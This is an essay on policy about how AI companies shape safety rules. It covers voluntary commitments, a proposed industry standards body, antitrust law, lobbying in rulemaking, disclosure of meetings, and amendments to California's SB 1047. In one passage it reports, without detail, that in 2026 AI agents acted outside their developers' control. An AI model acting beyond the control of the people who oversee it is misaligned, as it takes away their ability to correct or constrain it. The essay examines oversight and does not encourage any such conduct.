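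Developers have made similar promises before. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists commitments, including internal and external testing for biological and cyber dangers, that companies intended to keep until regulation covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept these promises. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was about half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than they published. This is a weakness of the commitments as much as of the study, because the commitments did not require companies to disclose what they had done.

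### The companies' own standards body

In September 2026 several developers asked for more than the accord provided. After a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control, Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted to let safety measures catch up. Kinnard's *'We can't stifle it'* (2026) reported that Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger and preferred to leave each company responsible for its own products. Altman promised the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for common standards within and between countries.

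OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which cites The Information.

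Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. A Chinese account of the same reporting, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had openly opposed the plan, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first. If so, some companies helped to defeat public oversight of others that had asked for it. This disagreement makes it harder to treat the industry as a single interest, although asking for oversight doesn't prove that a company wants strict rules.

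The companies are modelling SAFA on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them and expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that self-regulation by brokers works only because of that agency, and that SAFA would have no equivalent overseer. Nobody has announced what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards.

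SAFA would also decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the working group doesn't expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although stronger models could bring them in later. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will shut out rivals, especially publishers of open models, who might struggle to take part in writing them. Both kinds of capture are possible, since the founders could set a threshold that places no burden on them or a test that only large companies can afford.

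### Antitrust law and agreements between rivals

Developers have described antitrust law as the main obstacle to cooperating on safety, according to Austin. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to write safety standards, and Austin compares this commitment to a soft antitrust waiver. But the President's signature doesn't change the law, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, is already investigating some of the signatories. Austin warns that the administration could approve cooperation it likes and threaten companies over cooperation it doesn't, such as an agreement to slow down.

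Companies that register a joint research venture with the government already face a more lenient antitrust test and no longer risk triple damages. A 2004 law extended similar treatment to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them. Sharing test methods or incident reports would rarely hurt competition, so developers probably need little more protection for that. An agreement to delay releases or limit computing power carries more legal risk because it restricts what the companies sell, and antitrust law is strictest about such restrictions.

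Only Congress could grant a proper antitrust exemption for safety cooperation. How the exemption was worded would matter more than whether it existed, because antitrust law also protects the public from rigged standards. In 1980 steel companies learned that a new edition of the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law, might approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. They recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against the pipe, which lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could not escape an antitrust suit by calling this lobbying. It is one of the few cases in which an industry's intent and actions are clear enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

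A safe exemption would therefore list the activities it covers, such as sharing incident reports or agreeing on a test. It would require companies to publish their agreements and cover only those a federal agency had approved. Slowing development may be a good idea, but the decision affects everybody, so three or four companies should not be able to make it privately on terms that are also profitable for them.

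### The arguments for and against

Companies can write a standard without waiting for Congress, and they know which tests are possible. They are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though it leaves questions open. Zuckerberg defended it as a start that the whole industry could agree on. This is a fair point, since members of the industry disagreed publicly that month about whether there was much to worry about.

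Speed is a weaker reason for letting companies help write standards and commitments than it seems. Europe's standards are late, and companies signed the American commitments of 2023 and 2026 quickly because those commitments left out the difficult parts. Agreeing on a proper test of hacking ability would still take months.

On 16 September, two weeks before the accord, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, to require independent audits and not to override stronger state laws. They acknowledged progress on voluntary transparency, but argued that it goes only as far as the companies allow.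 In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, an article for Brookings, Wheeler (2026) also argues that self-regulation isn't enough and that developers' decisions need to serve the public interest.

Older industries offer better evidence than the summer's incidents and companies' past conduct, which the letter relies on. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care, with codes of conduct but no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the pollution records of members and other chemical companies. It found no sign that the programme had sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

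The nuclear industry had more success. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies running American reactors set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it had improved safety, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could step in when a plant ignored the institute's advice. Reactor owners also knew that one more accident could ruin them all. Frontier developers may share that fear, but they compete for customers far more fiercely than electricity companies did. They also have no federal regulator to step in, and in that respect the accord is closer to Responsible Care.

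### How to limit self-serving standards

Several existing safeguards would let an agency use a standard that companies helped to write without simply accepting their preferences.

| Safeguard | Where it exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government sets the goal and companies propose the method | EU harmonised standards | A vague goal lets the method decide how much danger is acceptable |
| Public money for public-interest members | The four organisations that the EU funds | They have no vote, and few have AI specialists |
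| An agency must approve the standard | FINRA's rules | The agency needs staff who can find the flaws |
| Standards expire | American National Standards, which lapse after ten years without renewal | Ten years is far too long for AI |
| Somebody else assigns and pays the auditor | An experiment with factories in India | There are few qualified AI auditors |

The last has the strongest evidence. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80%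 less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model's controls work. Even so, under the accord the company hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. SAFA would go a little further and certify auditors, but the companies being audited would run the body that decides who qualifies. An agency could instead keep a list of approved auditors, collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself. With so few candidates, it would also need to check each one's past work for developers.

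*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills now before Congress that divide the work of setting standards and testing models differently. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the safety standards and place its own evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would leave the testing to independent organisations. The FRONTIER Act would also leave testing to independent organisations, and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would remove most of the companies' influence over standards, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, and the government would have to hire people who could write the standards.

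Separating the goal from the method is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and the official writing the cyberattack rule can do it without a new law on standards. The agency would specify what a model must not be able to do and how sure the developer must be, and a standards body could then write the test. The agency should adopt a particular dated version through notice and comment, because a rule that referred to "the current standard" would let the companies change the law by editing their own document. It would be sensible for that version to expire after two years. The agency's own test should then apply, so that developers have a reason to update the standard on time.

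## Written comments and private meetings with officials

An American agency that wants to require a test of AI models' hacking ability has to publish the proposal and invite public comment. A developer, a hospital and a retired engineer can all write in, and anyone can read their comments in the docket. Companies also call officials and visit their offices, often months before there is a proposal to comment on, and those conversations may leave no public record.

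### What companies put in the docket

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments from 40 AI dockets that ten federal agencies opened to propose rules or ask for information. It leaves out comments shorter than two pages, form letters and duplicates, and uses software to find the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. The table shows how many sources each kind of commenter cited for every source a business cited, in comments of the same length. An asterisk marks a difference too uncertain to rely on.

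| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

These companies mostly cited websites, whereas companies trying to achieve information capture by swamping an agency with studies would cite many studies. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to them.

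Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited work by their own organisation. Of 779 commenters, 56% did so at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of these citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Officials deciding whose evidence needs a second look would therefore do better to check individual organisations rather than types of organisation. When companies cited their own research, however, 64% of it consisted of preprints, which are papers that no journal has yet reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The company figure rests on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research, but officials may still see a company's results before outside experts have checked them.

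These findings are reassuring only about written comments. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any agency acted on the evidence. They left out the reports and articles that commenters attached, which is where a company trying to overwhelm an agency would put most of its material. Many of the dockets have not led to any regulation, so companies had less at stake than they would if an agency proposed a binding rule. And a company that can explain its position to an official in person has less need to write it down, so a thin comment may come from a company that has already made its case privately.

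### How far comments change a rule

*Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a dispute among scholars over whether comments matter. Some see notice and comment as largely for show, because the agency has already made its decision, while others think comments inform the rule even though many people never take part.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied forty little-noticed rules from four agencies. Businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%, and the agencies' changes tended to favour business, according to a summary in Wagner, Barnes and Peters's *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). An earlier study by Marissa Golden found no such bias. The agencies she studied mostly resisted major changes, and when they did change a proposal, they sided with commenters who already supported it.

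*Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) covers far more rules, 854 from 2017 to 2023. Tran and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited in those rules led to no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

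These results are compatible. An agency can reject most of the comments it cites, while the changes it does make favour business. Love's count also gives every cited comment equal weight, whether it concerned a misprint or the threshold at which a rule applies. So an official who cites OpenAI forty times in the explanation of a rule may have conceded less than one who cites it twice but gives way on the only thing the company cared about.

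The evidence in comments seems to matter more than the number of people who send them. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Other researchers have found that mass campaigns of near-identical letters have little measurable influence. A university laboratory that reran an agency's hacking test and got a different score would probably do more good than a petition with ten thousand signatures. The agency can let outsiders rerun its tests by publishing the code and results with the proposed rule, leaving out anything an attacker could use.

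A government can also use AI to read the comments it receives. Tran and colleagues had Google's Gemini extract citations from comments, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations that people had marked by hand. That isn't accurate enough to decide which comments deserve an answer, but it would help a small staff find the ones with evidence nobody else has supplied.

### Why companies get in touch early

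Courts require agencies to let people comment on every significant part of a rule, so an agency that changes its proposal too much may have to start again. Officials therefore try to get the text nearly right before they publish it. The most important negotiation happens at that stage, before the public sees anything, and whoever helps officials then has a large influence on the final version.

Lawyers know this and tell their clients to get involved before the agency publishes its proposal. Coglianese interviewed people involved in EPA rules for his doctoral thesis. According to one corporate official, his company spent about nine months writing a complete 300-page regulation and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started work. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said. E. Donald Elliott, once the EPA's chief lawyer, compared notice and comment to Kabuki, the highly stylised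 Japanese theatre, because the process formally displays something that really happens elsewhere.

Officials have good reason to take part. An EPA official told Coglianese that without industry's help the agency would be consulting textbooks and writing "rules that are ridiculous". An AI agency that had never run a frontier model would be in a similar position.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters measured how lopsided these early contacts can be by examining the dockets of 90 rules on toxic air pollutants that the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009. The agency did not have to record contacts before a proposal, but it had logged hundreds for these rules.

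| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Written comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

Before the proposal, the EPA had 120 informal contacts with industry for each one with a public interest group. State regulators averaged nine contacts. Industry also commented on all 90 rules, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half.

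The EPA had a legitimate reason for some of the imbalance. The law required it to base its limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved, so it had to ask the plants. But the 84 contacts per rule in the table don't include the other 86 that came from formal requests of this kind.

Of the significant changes made after comments came in, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. These figures are uncertain because the researchers could not reliably separate large changes from small ones, and the students who classified the changes often disagreed about some categories. The researchers also usually could not see who had asked for a change, so they assumed that industry wanted the weaker rule. Removing a requirement also carries less legal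 risk than adding one, because nobody can complain that it took them by surprise.

The researchers could not measure the effect of the early contacts because no draft existed from before industry got involved. A proposal that was already lenient when first published would therefore not count as weakened.

Industry could also press for changes again once a rule was final. The EPA revised about 70% of the 90 rules at least once, mostly without notice and comment. Judges reviewed only 8% of the same rules, according to Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*.

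### Do private conversations get results?

Susan Webb Yackee, who co-wrote the 2006 study, asked people about their private contacts with officials for *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012). She chose 19 rules from seven transport agencies, including those responsible for car safety and hazardous cargo. Each rule had begun with an advance notice, in which an agency puts questions to the public before drafting a rule. Her team telephoned a sample of the people who had answered these notices, and 133 agreed to talk.

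Of the 126 who answered the question about private contacts, 49 had also contacted transport officials outside the comment process, usually face to face. Half of those 49 thought it had made a moderate or large difference. Yackee then compared what each person had asked for in writing with what the agency did next. The chance that the rule moved in the direction a person wanted was 58% without a private contact and 82% with one.

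The gap seemed wider for rules the agency abandoned (about 41 percentage points) than for rules it finished (18 points). Private lobbying may therefore be better at stopping a rule than at shaping one. But only seven rules were abandoned, and Yackee calls this part of the evidence suggestive.

Her study does not prove that the conversations caused the changes, because officials may prefer to meet people they already agree with, and people who expect to win may be more likely to call. She also measured only whether a rule moved toward more or less regulation, so someone who wanted a small exemption counted as a winner if the agency scrapped the whole rule.

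Businesses accounted for 31% of the people who reported one of these conversations, while government bodies, mostly state transport departments, accounted for 39%. Businesses also rated their own influence lowest. This is far from the EPA's 120 to 1, probably because organisations other than businesses had useful knowledge. State transport departments maintain roads and inspect bridges, so federal officials could ask them as well as the manufacturers. At the EPA, few organisations outside the regulated industries knew how a particular factory controlled its fumes.

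A frontier AI rule looks more like the EPA's, because a few companies hold most of the facts. California and New York could eventually fill the role of the transport departments as they receive developers' reports under their new laws. For now, Britain's AISI and private evaluators are the best substitutes.

### What the law says about private contacts

Lawyers call a private communication about a pending rule an ex parte contact. The term comes from the courts, where it means that a judge has heard from one side without the other, which is usually a serious breach of ethics. Congress banned such contacts in the few rulemakings that agencies conduct like trials, but did not address them in ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking.

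The federal appeals court in Washington tried to fill the gap in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had been deciding which films and sports events pay-television channels could show, and interested companies had lobbied commissioners privately while the rule was pending. The court held that these contacts were unfair to everyone else. It feared there had been one record for the public and "another for the Commission and those 'in the know'". The court said that once an agency had published a proposal, officials should refuse to discuss it privately and, if a discussion happened anyway, put an account of it in the public file.

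The same court relaxed that strict approach later in 1977, when it accepted private discussions about children's television because the public had also had a real chance to take part. The next year the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop inventing procedures that Congress had not required. *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) concerned EPA limits on pollution from coal-fired power stations. The EPA had received many calls, letters and visits after the comment period closed. The Washington court upheld the rule because the agency had put most of them in the docket, early enough for the public to respond. The docket omitted some meetings, including one with President Carter, but the court said an agency did not have to record every contact.

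*Costle* is still the leading case, and courts often cite it for the view that private contacts are generally lawful in this kind of rulemaking. The Federal Register (2018) describes an exception, dating from a 1959 case about television channels, that makes private contacts unlawful when a rule settles "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege".

A rule that applies one hacking test to every frontier developer would not normally fall under that exception. A decision on whether a particular Anthropic model has crossed the threshold comes closer, because it could be worth a great deal of money to Anthropic's rivals. The agency would be wise to bar private lobbying on decisions about single models, even if a court would not require it.

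Soon after *Home Box Office*, the Administrative Conference (ACUS) opposed a general ban on private contacts in its Recommendation 77-3. It thought a ban would make rulemaking slow and rigid and might stop agencies learning what they needed to know. It also named three dangers of private contacts: secret conversations may influence officials, courts may not see important information, and other people cannot reply to what they have not heard. Publishing letters and summaries of conversations deals with the first two. ACUS admitted that it had no simple answer to the third, because a rule may interest thousands of people and an agency cannot include them all in its meetings.

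In Recommendation 2014-4, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advised agencies to treat private contacts differently before and after they publish a proposed rule. Before publication, agencies should not restrict these contacts, although they may disclose them. Afterward, they should publish everything they receive in writing, along with who took part in each conversation, when and where it took place, and what people said. If an agency wants to use significant new information that arrives after the comment period, it should disclose the information and consider letting people comment again. Agencies should also offer meetings without regard to viewpoint, and hold a public meeting if they cannot see everyone who asks.

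### A ban, or a meeting with a memo

American agencies have tried three ways of handling private meetings once a proposal is out.

| | Ban | Permit but disclose | Disclose, with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Federal railway regulators, 1977 to 2018 | Federal Communications Commission | Surface Transportation Board, since 2018 |
| Private meetings | Forbidden, unless the regulator waived the ban | Allowed until shortly before the commission votes | Allowed until 20 days before the deadline for reply comments |
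| What goes in the docket | Written comments only | Names of those present, with the data and arguments they heard | The same, plus the date, the place and any handouts |
| Deadline | None needed | Two business days | Two business days, and the board then has five days to post it |

The FCC still bans private contacts in "restricted" proceedings, which include many disputes between particular parties. For most rules it uses a "permit-but-disclose" system, in which the company that asked for the meeting writes a memo about it. Under federal regulations, the memo must describe what the company argued, generally in more than a sentence or two, and not just list the topics. If the company only repeated points from its earlier comments, it may cite the pages instead.

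The FCC's *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?* explains that the company must also send a copy of the memo to the officials it met, who can then spot omissions. The deadline gets shorter as a decision approaches. If the meeting falls on the day the commission announces the agenda for its vote, a 2011 FCC order requires the memo by the next business day and any reply by the business day after that.

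The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, was slower to adopt disclosure. Its predecessor banned private contacts in rulemaking in 1977, calling them "just as improper" there as anywhere else. In 2015 and 2016 the board waived the ban for two rules, and railways and their customers both liked the result. Grain shippers said they could explain their service problems far better when staff could ask them questions. The board then proposed a permanent change, which it adopted in *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (2018).

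A railway union objected, warning of a "closed door" tribunal and saying that people far from Washington would lose out. The Western Coal Traffic League, which represents coal shippers, argued that everyone would feel obliged to ask for a meeting and that large railways could afford more of them. The league wanted the board to videotape any meetings it held. The board answered that people could join by telephone or video and that anyone could respond in writing to the published summaries.

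In 2025 the railways asked for looser rules. The Surface Transportation Board's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2026) describes how the system has worked. Companies tend to ask for meetings in the short gap between the first round of comments and the cut-off, which strains the board, and it has had to waive the cut-off once. The board thinks that written summaries "have worked well", but it is judging its own procedure.

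The board is now considering letting companies meet staff without a board member present, and setting the cut-off case by case. The Freight Rail Customer Alliance, a group of shippers, fears that companies with the most money would save their best arguments for private meetings at the end. The board says it "strongly discourages" this, but a company that thinks it can win this way will do it anyway.

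For AI, disclosing private meetings is better than banning them. An official who doesn't understand why a model scored higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones needs to ask the people who ran the test, and may need to ask again if the answer makes no sense. A ban would also be hard to enforce against companies whose staff constantly see officials on other business. The company can write the memo of the meeting, as at the FCC, but an official who was present should then correct and sign it so that the company doesn't control the record.

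### The White House's meeting log

A developer that fails to persuade the agency can try the President's staff. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews important rules before an agency proposes them and again before it makes them final. Each review can last 90 days. In February 2025 President Trump extended the reviews to most independent agencies, including the FCC.

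Under President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, only the office's head or someone the head chooses may discuss a rule under review with outsiders. The office must invite the agency to these meetings, forward any written material to it within ten working days, and keep a public log of the dates, people and subject. The log is online, often with the handouts attached, but it does not summarize what anyone said, so it reveals less than an FCC memo.

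The office's records are still useful for counting who attends its meetings. *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (2011), by Steinzor, Patoka and Goodwin, used them to examine 1,080 meetings over almost ten years. Industry supplied 65% of the outside participants and public interest groups 12%. The authors' organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform, wants stronger regulation, but the records are the government's own and anyone could repeat the count.

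Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied whether more than 1,500 rules changed during these reviews. Rules were more likely to change when outside groups had lobbied the office. Change was even more likely when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. Companies probably lobby hardest on rules that are already likely to change, so some of those rules would have changed anyway. The changes also may not have been the ones companies asked for.

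Clinton's order partly addresses this by requiring agencies to publish the changes they made between sending a draft to the office and issuing the rule, and to identify which ones the office suggested. Agencies have not always done so. The official writing the cyberattack rule can put both the draft and the final rule in the docket on the day of publication, so that readers can compare the changes with the list of meetings.

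### Where disclosure should start for AI rules

Disclosure that started only when the proposal came out, as ACUS recommends, would have missed most of the contacts that Wagner, Barnes and Peters counted. ACUS reasons that early conversations help an agency gather information and build agreement, and that companies may speak more freely when there is no public record. Yackee, whose results show how much those conversations can matter, also thinks some secrecy at this stage may be worth having.

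The railways' trade association and the coal shippers, who agree on little, both opposed that view in the case of the 2018 railway rule. They wanted disclosure to begin as soon as the board issued an advance notice, because people would hesitate to write detailed comments if the board might reject them over a conversation they knew nothing about. The railways also noted that the Transportation Department recommends disclosure from the advance notice and that the Federal Aviation Administration requires it even earlier.

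The board refused, saying that any information it relied on would be evident in the proposal and that an earlier rule had drawn 25 comments after informal talks. But a proposal contains only what the agency decided to include. If a developer talked an official out of requiring outside testing, the public would not know that anyone had considered the requirement.

An AI agency could disclose that a meeting took place before it discloses what was said. Starting with its first discussion of a possible rule with a developer, it would log the date, company, attendees and subject of each meeting and publish the log monthly. In 1995, President Clinton told agencies to drop most restrictions on contacts before a proposal, but he expressly allowed rules requiring this much disclosure. When the agency proposed the rule, it would publish a summary of each conversation and every document it had received.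 From then on, companies would file a memo on each conversation within two business days.

Yackee found that people with private contacts were 62% more likely than others to have given officials wording for the rule. If an agency uses a definition or other wording supplied by a developer, it should name the developer in the proposal.

A monthly log is useful mainly because it comes out while the agency can still act on it. An official who sees 84 contacts with industry and one with a public interest group can call some hospitals and security researchers before drafting the rule. If she doesn't, reporters can ask why. Critics would still lack the staff to match the companies, but answering a call from the agency takes them much less work than finding out for themselves that a rule is coming.

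Coglianese and colleagues would object that a company willing to disagree with the rest of its industry needs privacy, and a monthly log would expose it. To limit this harm, the agency's head could give written approval to keep an entry out of the log until the proposal is published, with the log still showing how many entries are withheld. The log should never name employees who report a danger inside their company.

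### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Some of what a developer tells an agency should not go in a public file. A description of how a model broke into a power company's network could help somebody do the same, and details of how a company trains its models are valuable to its rivals. ACUS has accepted since 1977 that agencies may withhold anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, whose exemptions include classified information and trade secrets. Federal law also makes it a crime for an official to reveal a trade secret without authority.

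Companies tend to ask for more secrecy than they need. In 2005 the EPA told GAO that about 95% of notices about new chemicals contained information the company had marked confidential. Checking these claims took staff time, so the agency challenged few of them. In 2016 Congress required companies to justify most claims when they made them, told the EPA to review many of them, and made most expire after ten years unless the company justified them again. An AI agency should have similar rules, but claims should expire sooner, since few details of a frontier model will be worth hiding for ten years.

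The railway board's method for confidential material would suit AI well. A company that presents secret information at a private meeting must file two versions of its summary, one complete and one for the public. A protective order limits who may read the complete version and what they may do with it. For an AI rule, the readers could be independent researchers who do not work for another developer and promise not to reveal what they read. They would also need clearance for any classified material.

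The agency could sort most submissions along these lines:

| What the company submits | What the public sees | Who sees the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a hacking test | Number of attempts and successes, test conditions, safeguards on or off | Government testers see the attack steps |
| Cost of a safeguard | The total, the method of calculating it and the range across companies | Independent economists see each company's accounts |
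| Flaws in other companies' software | That the model found some, and how serious they were | The software's maker, then everyone once it has fixed them |
| An argument about how strict the rule should be | All of it | Nobody needs special access |

The last row matters most. A company may have a good reason to hide how its model works, but it has no good reason to hide its opinion that the threshold should be higher, so an agency should refuse to accept such an opinion in confidence.

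Even under a careful system, the public has to take some things on trust. The agency can reduce this problem by not basing any important part of the rule on evidence that no independent person has been able to examine. If a developer says a safeguard would cost $200 million but won't let anyone outside the agency see why, the official should give the figure little weight and say so in the docket. This gives companies that want their figures to count a reason to disclose more of the evidence behind them.

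Comments from the public need screening too. A well-meaning researcher might attach a working attack to prove that a test is too easy. The agency should withhold the file, publish a description of its contents, and pass it to the government's testers, since it may be the best evidence in the docket.

### Decisions that never have a docket

All of these procedures depend on there being a rule. Much of what the US government does about AI takes another form.

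Agencies can issue guidance, which explains how they interpret a law or what they think companies should do, without notice and comment. ACUS left guidance out of its 2014 recommendation, even where an agency chooses to ask for comments on it. Guidance does not bind anyone in theory, but NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk already gives companies in Texas a possible legal defence. A developer that helped to shape the next edition in private meetings would influence the law in Texas without any record in a docket. NIST and CAISI are free to log such meetings.

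The public can see less of how voluntary agreements are made. The September accord, CAISI's testing agreements with developers and the classified testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 all came out of talks between companies and officials, and none of the procedures described above applied to them. People who want to know what the companies asked for have to file requests under the Freedom of Information Act and perhaps sue, as the Protect Democracy Project did. The European Commission also held its own workshops with developers while experts drafted the Code of Practice, but it published most of the drafts.

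These rules also mostly don't cover White House staff. The regulatory office must log meetings about a rule it is reviewing, but a call to a presidential adviser about an executive order does not go in the log. When technology leaders reportedly called President Trump's circle in May 2026 and he put off signing the broader testing order, the public learned of it from reporters.

Congress has the weakest disclosure rules, although only Congress can give an AI agency the power to write binding rules. Companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports on how much they spent, which bills and issues they worked on, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or a particular agency. The companies do not have to name the legislators they met or describe what they asked for. An individual counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of her work for a client, so a chief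 executive who discusses an AI bill with a senator over dinner will usually not be named in the reports.

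## Checking a finished rule for capture

Once a rule is final, an auditor, a journalist or a legislator can examine its text for signs that companies shaped it in their own favor. No federal agency has issued a binding safety rule for frontier models, so the best American cases to study are three state bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

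Legislators and governors negotiated all three. The Advisory Committee Act covers only federal bodies, and the rules on ex parte contacts bind agencies, so neither applied to the meetings where politicians settled the text.

### Working backwards from the text

1. Write down the rule's public aim before reading any company's letter. Take it from the statute behind the rule or from an independent report, and make it specific enough for somebody to dispute, as Carpenter and Moss require.
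2. Put the successive drafts side by side, with their dates.
3. Match each change to the letters, comments and meetings that asked for it. Note who else asked, who objected, and which requests the drafters refused.
4. Look for a reason that officials gave in public, and check whether experts without a stake accepted it.
5. Work out who gains. A rule can help large companies by being weak, or by costing newcomers more than they can afford.
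6. Look for evidence that a company meant to steer the rule away from its aim, such as internal papers, identical wording from supposed rivals, or a threat.

The auditor should then judge separately whether the text moved toward what the industry wanted, whether the industry caused that change, and whether the change left the public worse off. The evidence is often strong on the first question and thin on the last, and a single verdict of "captured" would hide that difference.

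### Why a matching request proves little

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove from SB 1047 a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and in August they did. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had told an audience at the start-up incubator Y Combinator in July that he was open to dropping the division. Founders in the audience also wanted the bill weakened. A reader can't tell from the letter alone whose argument persuaded Wiener, or whether he needed persuading.

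A company may also be right. SB 1047 originally required developers to list their safety tests before they began training a model, and Anthropic objected that nobody could do this reliably for a training run lasting months. An engineer with no stake in the company could easily have made the same objection.

Companies also ask for many changes. Anthropic's letter requested 15, so a legislator who rewrote half the bill for his own reasons would have matched several of them by accident. The auditor therefore needs to know which requests were refused as well as which were granted.

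Finding no match doesn't show that a rule is free of capture either, because a company can make its request in a private meeting or get what it wants into the first draft. Changes deserve the most suspicion when only interested companies wanted them, nobody explained them in public, and independent experts had advised against them.

### SB 1047: many concessions, mostly explained

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor. No expert report existed to set a benchmark, so the benchmark has to be the bill's own aim of stopping these models from causing mass casualties or enormous damage.

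The drafts are easy to compare because LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists the ten amended versions between March and August. The most important changes came in mid-August, three weeks after Anthropic (2024) sent its list. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, published an explanation of them.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
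|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main duties, and the board overseeing them grew from five members to nine |
| No penalties before harm occurs, except in narrow cases | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
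| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Refused |

In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but was not certain.

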